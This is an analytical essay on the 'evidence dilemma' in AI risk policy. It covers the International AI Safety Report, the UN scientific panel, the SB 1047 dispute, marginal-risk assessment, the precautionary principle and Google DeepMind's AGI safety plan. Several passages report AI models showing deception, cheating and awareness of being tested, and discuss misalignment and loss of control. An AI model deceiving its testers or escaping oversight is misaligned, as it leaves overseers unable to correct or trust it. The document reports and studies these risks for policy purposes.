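# The evidence dilemma and the standard of proof in official rankings of AI risk

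## What the evidence dilemma is and how official reports state it

The evidence dilemma is the choice between acting on a risk from artificial intelligence while the evidence for it is weak and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late. Readers of AI policy know the term from the *International AI Safety Report*, a series of scientific assessments that began after a government summit in 2023. A United Nations scientific panel has since used it too. Both deal mainly with general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT.

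The two bodies choose which risks to describe and how firmly to describe them, but they do not tell governments what to do. Governments asked for these descriptions so that they could respond to each risk in proportion to its severity and likelihood. The amount of proof a risk needs before it gets a prominent place in such a document can therefore affect how governments respond to it.

### The two bodies

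In November 2023 the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the countries present agreed to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, has chaired the report from the start. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition by 75 experts, came out in May 2024 for the next summit, in Seoul. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, had 96 contributors and came out in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second full edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, and it came out in February 2026.

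More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union and the OECD, nominate an advisory panel that comments on the drafts. The writers decide what to do with the comments. They may not recommend policy, so they summarise the science and leave politicians to choose how cautious to be. The writers took no input from companies on the interim report, to avoid conflicts of interest, but companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta reviewed drafts of the two full editions.

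All three editions sort risks into the same three categories. The first is malicious use, or misuse: harm that people cause deliberately with the help of AI, such as fraud or cyberattacks. Malfunctions are harms that nobody intended. They run from bad medical advice to loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the wide use of AI across society, for example the loss of jobs. (The European Union's AI Act gives "systemic risk" a different meaning, large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

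The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly created in 2025, published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. Like the Bletchley writers, they aim to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and they present their text as a broad consensus in which no member has to endorse every point. Their first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

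The two bodies share some of the same people, so their descriptions of the same dilemma are not independent. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel with Maria Ressa, and several other members, including Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, have advised on the Bletchley series.

### Kinds of evidence, and how much is enough

The Bletchley writers draw on very different kinds of evidence. The most direct is recorded harm, such as a fake intimate image of a real person or a fraud committed with a cloned voice. Even here, Bengio and his co-writers found many incident reports about harmful fake content in 2025 but no reliable statistics on how often it happens.

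Field studies follow AI systems in ordinary use. Bengio and colleagues cite one in medicine, covering more than 300,000 interactions, in which models with strong test scores still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

Laboratory tests are quicker and easier to control. Some test a model on a set of standard problems. Others, called uplift studies, compare how well people do a potentially harmful task with and without an AI system. But it is hard to tell whether the results hold outside the laboratory. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks.

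Other evidence concerns systems that do not exist yet. Some of it comes from modelling. The 2026 edition includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and four OECD scenarios for 2030, which range from stagnation to accelerating progress. Other evidence comes from theory, in which researchers use what they know about how developers build these systems to work out how they might behave. In a typical theoretical argument, researchers start from the fact that the mathematical goal used in training captures only part of what the developer wants, then consider how that gap would affect the behaviour of a much more capable system.

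Bengio and colleagues call the resulting evidence base "uneven". They write that harms from AI-generated media and from cybersecurity vulnerabilities now have robust empirical support, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. It is useful to separate demonstrated evidence, which comes from recorded harm or tests of existing systems, from forecasts, models and theory. The division is imperfect because a laboratory test can demonstrate that a system is able to do something dangerous without showing that anyone has been harmed or will be.

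An evidentiary threshold is the amount and kind of evidence a risk must have before a body lists it, ranks it highly or acts on it. The same body can set a different threshold for each of these decisions. The Bletchley series has a low threshold for listing a risk, since theory and modelling can be enough, but it is stricter about individual sources. In 2025 the writers looked for original work that engages with earlier research, answers objections in good faith, explains its methods, states its limits and has influenced other scientists. They did not require peer review, because the field moves too quickly for it.

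The kind of evidence matters as much as the amount. A government that acts only on recorded harm cannot prevent the first case. It also matters who has to prove what. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Nobody had shown that the models would help, but the developers treated the uncertainty as sufficient reason to act, which is a much lower threshold than proof of danger.

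Companies also produce a good deal of the evidence. The interim edition's reference list marks with an asterisk each source published by an AI company and each preprint with at least half its authors at such companies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. Anyone who demands strong evidence is therefore partly asking the firms whose products are in question to supply it, and they can be slow to do so.

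### What counts as a ranking

Neither body lists the risks in order of importance. Bengio and colleagues describe prioritising among them as a challenge for policymakers. Readers have to infer the official ranking (the order of priority that a government or intergovernmental document gives to AI risks) from which risks are in scope, the words used to describe their status, and the mandates that governments give to agencies.

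Scope is the easiest of these to check, but it is also easy to misread, because an omission need not mean that anyone thought the subject unimportant. The 2025 edition has separate sections on 13 risks and the 2026 edition on eight, with none on bias, privacy, copyright or environmental damage, which all had their own sections in 2025. The writers narrowed the report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, because the dilemma is most acute where risks are least understood and because other bodies, including the UN panel, could cover the rest. They had not come to doubt the harms they dropped, and a year earlier had put biased outputs and privacy violations among the harms that were "already well established". The General Assembly confined the UN panel to non-military matters, so the panel leaves out autonomous weapons, as well as the malicious use of chemical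 and biological technologies where it touches the military domain.

The words for a risk's status need similar care. The 2025 edition separated well-established harms from risks for which evidence was "gradually emerging". The 2026 edition said that some risks are already materialising, with documented harms, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. Strictly, these terms grade only the evidence, and a risk with thin evidence can still deserve first place because so much is at stake. But an official who reads "documented" beside one risk and "uncertain" beside another may well assume the first is more urgent. Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee to the advisory panel, raised a related concern in the interim edition, where he recorded his view that its general tone was excessively negative and that this could weaken its effect on policymakers.

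Mandates are the strongest sign, because they commit staff and money. These reports reveal the least about mandates, since they do not advise governments on what to set up. The evidence has to come from national decisions. Britain, for example, changed the name of the institute that helps run the Bletchley series from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Chapter order is weaker evidence. Malicious use has come first in every edition, but no edition says that it is the most important risk.

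### How the wording has changed

The idea already appeared in the interim edition of May 2024, scattered across several passages. Bengio and his co-writers left it to policymakers to judge how much "prudence and caution" ambiguous risks call for. On regulation, they warned that gaps are very hard to fill afterwards in such a fast-moving market, because a fix may be out of date by the time it takes effect. Their conclusion came closer to giving advice than their own rule would suggest. They used the precautionary principle (roughly, that a lack of full proof is no reason to put off protection against a serious threat) to argue for an "urgent need" to broker consensus and put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. In these passages, they did not weigh the damage that premature regulation might do.

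The January 2025 edition includes both halves of the problem under the name "evidence dilemma". Official reports have since worded it in several ways that differ in meaning.

| Where | The danger of acting early | The danger of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio, January 2025, key findings | Measures may be "ineffective or unnecessary" | Society may be unprepared, or mitigation may be impossible |
| Same edition, executive summary | Measures may prove unnecessary | Society may be vulnerable to risks that emerge rapidly |
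| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026, executive summary | Governments may end up "entrenching ineffective interventions" | Society may be vulnerable to serious negative impacts |
| Same edition, introduction | Interventions may be "ineffective or even harmful" | Societies may be vulnerable to potential risks |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, July 2026, executive summary | None given | By the time evidence exists, it may be too late to decide |
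| Same report, section on governance | Decisions have "insufficient scientific grounding" | It may be too late to intervene |

The case against acting early became stronger between the first full edition and the second. An unnecessary measure wastes effort, which many people would accept in exchange for protection against a disaster. A harmful measure leaves someone worse off, and an entrenched one continues to do harm, or to do nothing, after everybody has seen the mistake. The case against waiting became slightly weaker, because the 2025 warning that delay could make mitigation impossible has no counterpart in the two 2026 statements. Little should be concluded from these changes, since each edition has two versions that differ from each other, and some of the change may be only redrafting. Still, anyone who quotes the evidence dilemma should say which wording they are using, because the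 2025 wording supports early action more than the 2026 wording does.

The UN wording, by contrast, favors early action. The panel's section on governance cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* but leaves out its concern about harmful and entrenched interventions. The only drawback of early action it mentions is that governments would have to decide without enough science. The public summaries favor early action more plainly. The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* states that governments need science to guide them, but that clear findings may come when it is "too late to act". The press release from the United Nations (2026) repeats this wording and quotes the Secretary-General, António Guterres, as saying that "the cost of waiting is rising".

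This wording gives a downside only for waiting, so it hardly describes a dilemma any more. It reads as an argument for acting soon, which may be a good argument, but the earlier wording left the question open. Elsewhere the panel does acknowledge the drawbacks of particular rules, though it leaves them out of its statement of the problem. It points to national laws that contradict one another and impose compliance costs, and it objects that banning all access to generative AI for minors would conflict with useful applications in education and health.

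Neither body treats the dilemma as hopeless. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio et al., 2025) says that early warning systems and risk management frameworks might reduce it. Some of these trigger specific safeguards when new evidence of a risk appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. The UN panel calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable" at the end of a discussion of measurement, which proposes tests that change as models improve, methods for looking inside a model, and monitoring after release. All of these measures would provide evidence sooner, but they would do less about the other risk in the dilemma, that a rule turns out to be a mistake.

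### An older problem, and what makes it real

The difficulty is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave it its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it easily, but they cannot foresee which changes they will want. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission in the first decade of the twentieth century, which considered the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads to be their most serious problem.

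The UN panel's wording is close to Collingridge's, but the 2026 wording differs from his. Collingridge warned that the technology becomes harder to change over time, while Bengio and colleagues warn that the rules do. Both can happen at once, and a government then has to choose which of the two to be stuck with. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong.

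That advice points to three conditions the dilemma requires. Evidence has to lag behind the technology, since otherwise a government could wait and lose nothing. Some of the harm has to be irreversible, or the government could wait, repair the damage and compensate the victims. And early rules have to be hard to undo, or it could legislate on a suspicion and repeal the law if the suspicion proved false.

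The lag has the best support of the three. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that rate held while a law took two years to pass, AI could by then complete such tasks at roughly 11 to 64 times their original length.

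The lag affected the Bletchley report itself. Its writers finished the first full edition on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI published results for a new model, o3, that beat every earlier model on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. Bengio had to add a note at the front admitting that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on one test that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. Evidence about a system's effects on society arrives even later than evidence about what it can do, and Bengio added that there was none yet about o3's effects in the real world.

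Irreversibility varies a great deal from one AI risk to another. In 2025, Bengio and his co-writers used the example of academic cheating with AI, which went from negligible to widespread within a year. This shows how fast a risk can grow, but it is a poor example of irreversibility because schools can change how they examine students. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are a better example because the developer cannot recall copies already in circulation. Irreversibility is almost part of the definition of loss of control. The evidence dilemma governments face is therefore severe for some risks and mild or absent for others.

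These reports offer the least support for the condition that early rules are hard to undo. The best example in the 2026 edition concerns rules that apply to a model only if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using computing power when the model answers a question instead of when they train it, so such a threshold may miss systems it ought to catch. This example shows how an early rule can stop working, but not that governments will be unable to replace it. Replacing it may still be difficult, because Bengio and colleagues attribute late laws to the years legislatures need to pass them, and amending a law may well take years too.

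## The case for demanding strong evidence before costly rules

A mistaken rule does damage until a legislature repeals it. In 2024, while California was deciding whether to pass a safety law for the most advanced AI models, a group of academics, a venture capitalist and two leading Democratic politicians argued that costly rules need strong evidence. They disagreed about what governments should do in the meantime, and some wanted governments to do a lot.

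Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that governments should adopt "highly committal" policy only where the proof of danger reaches a "high evidentiary standard". The group of seventeen, mostly computer scientists at American universities, feared that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risk could do more harm than good. They placed themselves between people who want strong regulation against extreme risks and people who want none.

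They also proposed four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on how much risk AI adds in each case, a list of possible policies, and a "blueprint" that matches policies to conditions. The blueprint is the most useful. People who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks more likely could agree now on what to do if a model shows a certain level of hacking skill, or if a certain kind of harm occurs.

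### How the argument runs

Rules cost money and restrict freedom, often for people who did not share the worry behind them. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised this concern in a statement to a US Senate forum. *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (Casado, 2023) argued that large companies would use licensing to shut out start-ups, that limits on open-source AI would cut off university researchers who cannot afford to build large models, and that China would gain. These are predictions too, and he gave no figures for them. People who ask for evidence of danger do not always hold claims of safety to the same standard. Casado also told the senators that recent advances had solved the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, which was untrue and still is.

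There is no limit to the number of speculative risks. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, point out that governments do not worry much about alien invasion, although it too could end humanity. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they explain why ranking these risks by the size of the possible disaster does not help. In an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, an official multiplies a harm by its probability, so a one-in-ten chance of a harm counts as a tenth of it. Some people treat extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it rules out every future generation. On that view, every scenario that ends in extinction becomes a top priority, even if its probability is tiny.

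Without a public standard of proof for judging claims about AI risk, the choice among them may fall to whoever has the best access to legislators. Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, complained that the debate had become a "free-for-all proxy battle" over everybody's anxieties about technology. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government's legitimacy depends on giving people reasons when it limits their freedom. They doubt that it could persuade those who benefit from open models to give them up because of a speculative future risk. A standard of proof gives legislators grounds to turn lobbyists away, though less reliably when the companies facing regulation hold much of the evidence.

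Evidence also helps a government aim its rule at the real cause. Suppose the fear is that a chatbot will help terrorists make a biological weapon. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) noted that much of the information was already on the internet and that getting it might not be the main obstacle. If so, restricting the chatbot would do little, while requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders would protect people whether or not the terrorists used AI. In his early 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. He supports compulsory screening but wants safeguards on AI models as well.

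### Why forecasts of catastrophe fall short

People who want early action often point to a probability, such as a 10 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a forecaster has only three ways to justify such a number to a sceptic. The first is to count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a reliable model. This works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones occur. There is no such model of technological progress and politics. The third is to rely on the forecaster's judgement.

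Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and specialist forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Even among the AI experts, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

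A good track record would not show whom to believe either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability of an event and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second forecaster would call a one-in-a-million danger a one-in-a-hundred danger. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two disagree on only about 1 per cent of events. On those events, their scores differ by an amount on the order of 0.01 under the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, so the average gap across all events is about 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. Each would have to make something like 100 million forecasts before a gap that small could be distinguished from chance variation. With the Brier score, another common measure, they would need about a trillion.

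Under the same grading, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so anyone who is unsure has a reason to give a higher estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people who take up AI research or forecasting are more likely than others to believe that AI will change the world.

This is a strong argument against basing a law on one of these numbers. It gives no reason to think the risk is small, because an estimate that nobody can check isn't evidence either way. Nor does it support Narayanan and Kapoor's further claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader of the essay asked how they could know that if such estimates are so unreliable. They had promised to defend the claim in a later essay, and here they mainly argue that the burden of proof is on whoever wants to restrict freedom,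 who must justify the estimate behind the restriction. Someone who thinks the burden belongs with the companies creating the risk can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about forecasting and still favour the restriction.

### A marginal-risk comparison

Bommasani, Casado and Kapoor all want governments to look at marginal risk, the risk AI adds beyond what existing tools make possible. Kapoor and his co-authors developed a six-step method for assessing it and tried the method on the fear that criminals would use open models to find software weaknesses automatically.

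They began by naming the threat and the possible attackers, from lone hackers to governments. Next they asked how serious the threat already was. Hackers had long had automated tools for finding flaws, and an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to guard against all of them. Third, they listed existing defences, such as finding and repairing flaws first or paying outsiders who report them.

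They then looked for evidence that open models made matters worse. They knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used one for this purpose, although sellers on the dark web advertised tools they said could do it. They also asked how easily defenders could respond, and found that people were already using language models to extend a popular tool for finding flaws. They concluded that the marginal risk was low and stated their assumptions, including that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

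The same steps led to the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Image-editing software had made these possible for years, but open models let people without expertise produce them in vast numbers. There were already victims, and the authors saw no good way to stop the models from spreading. They suggested acting against specially adapted models and the sites that distribute the images.

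Kapoor and colleagues published these answers in February 2024 and expected them to change as models and defences improved. In early 2026 Amodei wrote that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, including large-scale attacks for state espionage. He was not comparing open models with closed ones, so his claim does not prove the earlier assessment wrong. But the statement "we know of no case" was out of date within two years, about the time a major law takes to pass.

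A deeper problem with the method is choosing what to compare AI with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether the baseline should include AI systems already on the market, and if so whose. If each new model adds 10 per cent to the danger left by the one before, each increase looks modest, but after ten releases the danger is about 2.6 times its original level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this kind of growth, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes developers using inconsistent baselines that could hide it.

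Casado also uses "marginal risk" differently, to mean "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental change in policy, as the first internet worms did. The fake images might not count under his definition, since the offence is old, but they are the clearest case under the definition Kapoor and his co-authors use, because so much more of the harm now occurs. Legislators who promise to regulate marginal risks should say which definition they mean.

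Loss of control fits either version badly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) notes that such scenarios have no baseline, because the risk did not exist before AI did. All of the risk is therefore additional, which should in principle be a reason to take it seriously. But most of the six steps require information about past harm and existing defences, and there is little about either. Kapoor and his co-authors set AI takeover aside in a footnote as speculative.

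### The dispute over SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models for the ability to cause critical harm and put safeguards in place, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Wiener, who wrote the bill, had in mind chemical, nuclear or biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

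Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee of the US House of Representatives, wrote to Wiener in August 2024 to oppose his bill. She complained that it was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected demonstrable ones, such as discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She found "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would lead to mass casualties or weapons, and cited Kapoor and his co-authors. Her account of their work was accurate but partial. Their main finding was that six of the seven studies they examined were incomplete, which is a poor reason to set the risk aside. Her better argument was that developers did not yet have standard tests to establish that a model was safe, so the bill would make companies liable under guidance that did not exist.

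Lofgren classed weapons risks as hypothetical. In 2024, demanding demonstrated evidence favoured action on harms that had already reached the public and counted against rules on biological weapons, because the evidence on those weapons was still thin. Such a demand therefore does not automatically give priority to misuse risks that laboratories can test.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, five days after Bommasani and his co-authors published their proposal. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", but his main complaint was that the bill picked out models by size and cost, regardless of whether anyone used them in dangerous settings. He thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, which is itself a guess about the future. He also rejected waiting for proof of disaster, writing that "we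 cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reported that he would work on an empirical analysis of frontier models with Fei-Fei Li, one of Bommasani's co-authors. Wiener called any suggestion that his bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd".

### Objections and replies

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, call the four milestones "unworkably vague". They point out that a detailed public database of AI risks already existed when Bommasani and his co-authors asked for a list of them, so the first milestone had arguably already been met. One reply is that the milestones were meant as a research plan, not as a condition for all legislation. Bommasani and his sixteen co-authors returned to the subject in July 2025, with three new colleagues.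 They no longer used the phrase "high evidentiary standard", and their proposals were more specific. They asked governments to encourage testing before release, make large developers disclose more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers who probe AI models.

The objection still has merit, because neither text explains how much evidence a costly rule needs or who decides when there is enough. Progress on the second milestone has also been slow. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reported that most evaluations did not compare models systematically with existing alternatives, so a government that required this research before acting would still have been waiting.

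An unspecified standard of proof is also easy to raise. Amodei recalls sceptics arguing in 2023 that chatbots told would-be bioterrorists nothing they could not find on Google. When models began to offer more than that, he writes, the sceptics replied that models could not help with the whole process of making a weapon. By mid-2025, Anthropic's measurements suggested that models might be doubling or tripling the chance of success in some relevant areas. Amodei does not name the sceptics, and stricter questions are reasonable as the evidence improves. But agreeing on the test in advance would have settled whether anyone was raising the standard.

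Casper and his co-authors also object that five of the seventeen had commercial ties they did not disclose. Joelle Pineau, for instance, was a vice president at Meta, and Li had co-founded an AI company, World Labs. In October 2024 the group added a note that several of them had other affiliations, but it did not say what these were. It named many of them in 2025. The omission was a failing in a political proposal, but it does not make the argument wrong, and the other twelve signed the proposal too. Casado was more open about his interest. Fortune (2024) reported that he told a conference he "clearly" had a bias as a venture capitalist and should not be driving the conversation.

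The most serious charge against demanding strong evidence is that industries have used the same words to delay action. Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and ask readers to guess their sources. One is from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter against SB 1047 by Lofgren and other members of Congress. The resemblance is striking, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because by 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. An honest demand for strong evidence would therefore have led to action. The tobacco companies' offence was pretending that the evidence did not exist. The comparison should make legislators suspicious of anyone who never says what evidence would be enough, but it does not show that the evidence on AI is as strong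 as the evidence on smoking was.

### Which rules need strong evidence

A high bar for costly rules is compatible with a low bar for cheap ones, and most of these people accept both.

| Who | What should wait for stronger evidence | What can go ahead now |
|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | "Highly committal" policy | Early-warning tests, incident reporting, more transparency |
| Casado | Any departure from existing rules for computer systems | Research on marginal risk |
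| Narayanan and Kapoor | Restrictions on AI development | Policies that help even if the risk is negligible |
| Lofgren | The testing and liability duties in SB 1047 | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute |
| Newsom | Broad rules without an analysis of where AI is heading | Safety protocols and laws on known harms |

Casado would keep to existing law until researchers understand the marginal risks, which comes close to setting a high bar for any new rule. The others would permit a good deal of regulation, including some process rules, which govern how developers work but not what they build.

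They can still disagree about which side of the line a bill falls on. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" and stressed that it required no licence. Lofgren thought it would stop companies from releasing open models, because they would be liable for what strangers did with the models. Much of the dispute was about the bill's cost, so better evidence about the dangers of AI would not have resolved it.

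Early in 2026 Amodei took a similar position from inside the industry. He thought governments might eventually need to take much stronger action, but only on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". For now he favoured limited rules, chiefly transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047. His reason was that a law imposes costs on people who do not believe in the danger, and that they might be right.

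He did not expect every risk to meet his standard of evidence at the same time. He wrote that targeted legislation on biological weapons might soon be justified, because companies were learning what the risks were and what they could reasonably be asked to do about them. For AI systems that turn against the people who run them, he wanted disclosure first and stricter rules if evidence emerged to support them. He considered this danger potentially existential, but binding rules on it would probably come later under his standard because there was less to measure.

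## The case for acting before harm has been demonstrated

People who want governments to act sooner argue that binding rules on the gravest danger should not come last. After the first fraud with a cloned voice, a government can compensate the victim and tighten the rules before the next one. But if it waits for a severe and irreversible harm to prove the danger, the rules will come too late to prevent that harm.

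Yoshua Bengio doubts that governments can count on a small accident coming before a large one. If they could, the case for acting early would be much weaker, because they could wait for the small one. Hampson's 2026 profile, *Yoshua Bengio*, quotes him on the "Goldilocks accident" that worried computer scientists hope for, big enough to wake people up but too small to do serious damage to infrastructure or institutions. Bengio fears that the danger will grow gradually instead, and that people will get used to it and react too late.

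Bengio also thinks some warning signs have already appeared. In *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), a Transformer interview from before the launch of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, he said that a number of concerns "were only theoretical until this year". The new signs include deception, cheating and situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. These signs make loss of control a more credible danger, but they are weaker evidence of how likely it is, since a model can deceive a tester without being able to escape anyone's control.

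### Two forms of the precautionary principle

The idea that governments should act on incomplete evidence has its longest history in environmental law, where it is called the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, distinguishes weak forms of the principle from strong ones. His main example of the weak form is the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference in 1992. They agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A government can accept this weak form and still reject a particular law as too expensive.

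The strong form of the precautionary principle puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity, rather than on the public. A group of scientists, officials and activists endorsed this position in 1998 at a meeting at Wingspread, in Wisconsin. The strictest versions require the activity to stop until its supporters have shown that it will do no damage. For AI, this would require a developer to show that a model was safe before releasing it, or perhaps before training it.

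Most of the official AI texts rely on the weak form of the precautionary principle. Bengio invoked the principle by name in the 2024 interim edition, but he used it to call for research and consensus. The UN panel's warning that findings may come "too late to act" gives governments a reason to move early but leaves open who must prove what. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, goes further, arguing that where a technology creates a "nontrivial" risk of catastrophe, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, and that AI is a prime example. Unlike the Rio wording, this rule could justify expensive measures.

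The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) combines the two forms. Companies that sign it recognise that they will often need at least state-of-the-art safety measures, unless they can "conclusively" rule out large-scale risk with something less advanced. The developer carries the burden of proof, as in the strong form, but only has to prove that a simpler safeguard is enough. A company that can't prove this must adopt a better safeguard, but can still release the model. Several developers applied much the same rule to themselves in 2025 with their safeguards against biological weapons.

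### Google DeepMind's answer to the dilemma

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to handle the evidence dilemma. The paper is about artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that performs as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

For most risks they recommend a strategy of "observe and mitigate", in which a company releases its technology in stages, watches for harm through monitoring and incident reports, and then tightens its safeguards based on what it learns. They warn that premature rules can backfire, and point out that deregulating airlines brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

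They reject this strategy for severe harm, which they define as an incident consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. Human extinction clearly qualifies, but a self-driving car crash does not, because human drivers already cause fatal crashes all the time. They write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms between these extremes count as severe.

Their example is the Manhattan Project, where some scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They couldn't safely test this by setting off a bomb, so they had to rule it out by theoretical analysis. This is a very clear case for acting before harm has been proven. But the scientists could use physics to calculate the risk, and nobody has a comparable theory of how advanced AI will behave. An AI developer held to the same standard might never be able to prove that its system is safe.

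Shah and his co-authors work on a risk now only if foreseeable improvements in AI could produce the ability behind it, because precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to do harm. That includes misuse and misalignment, their term for an AI system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intentions. They defer superintelligence, systems that edit their own weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned), and "goal drift", in which a system learns so much while running that its goals change. Later evidence might show that one of these deferred worries was unfounded, or suggest a better safeguard.

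The deferred risks are mostly ways people could lose control of AI. The researchers also leave out gradual loss of control, in which no single system is at fault, because a developer can do little about it alone. They do invest in work on misalignment, a danger that has not yet caused a catastrophe. But although they reject waiting for severe harm, they end up waiting on several of the risks that are hardest to observe.

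### Whether AI has advanced without sudden jumps

Deferring a risk is safe only if there will be some warning before it arrives. Shah and colleagues therefore assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. They can accept surprises unless they are too large, frequent or general. For example, a sudden gain in one skill may be manageable because the model's other weaknesses would still stop it from carrying out a complicated plan. A model that went in one step from failing at such plans to completing them reliably would violate the assumption.

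The evidence they collected mostly supports it. A search through the history of technology found several jumps worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, but they were rare. In AI, one study predicted scores on broad tests after a tenfold increase in computing power with errors of up to 20 percentage points. That is a wide margin, since a model expected to score 50 per cent might score 70. On individual tasks, they found only a few cases of a model going from guessing to more than 90 per cent correct. Both cases they describe followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

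Other evidence is less direct. The doubling of software task lengths that the UN panel cites is very fast growth but not a sudden jump, and OpenAI's o3 surprised experts on particular tests. The assumption therefore seems to have held so far for general capabilities. Outsiders cannot check it properly because they would need to compare each model's abilities with the resources behind it, which companies do not always disclose. Even Shah and his co-authors had to use outside estimates of the computing power behind two of OpenAI's models.

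Governments should be less reassured by this than a laboratory might be. The assumption compares progress with the resources that go into it and sets no limit on progress per month. If AI systems start to do much of the research, research effort could grow enormously in a short time, and capabilities could increase sharply without breaking the assumption. Shah and his co-authors accept this and propose using the same AI systems to speed up safety research, although they find it hard to predict whether safety work would keep up in the longer term. A legislature that takes years to pass a law can't speed up its work in a similar way, so it may need to start work on a risk that a laboratory can still reasonably leave until later.

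### Late action and false alarms

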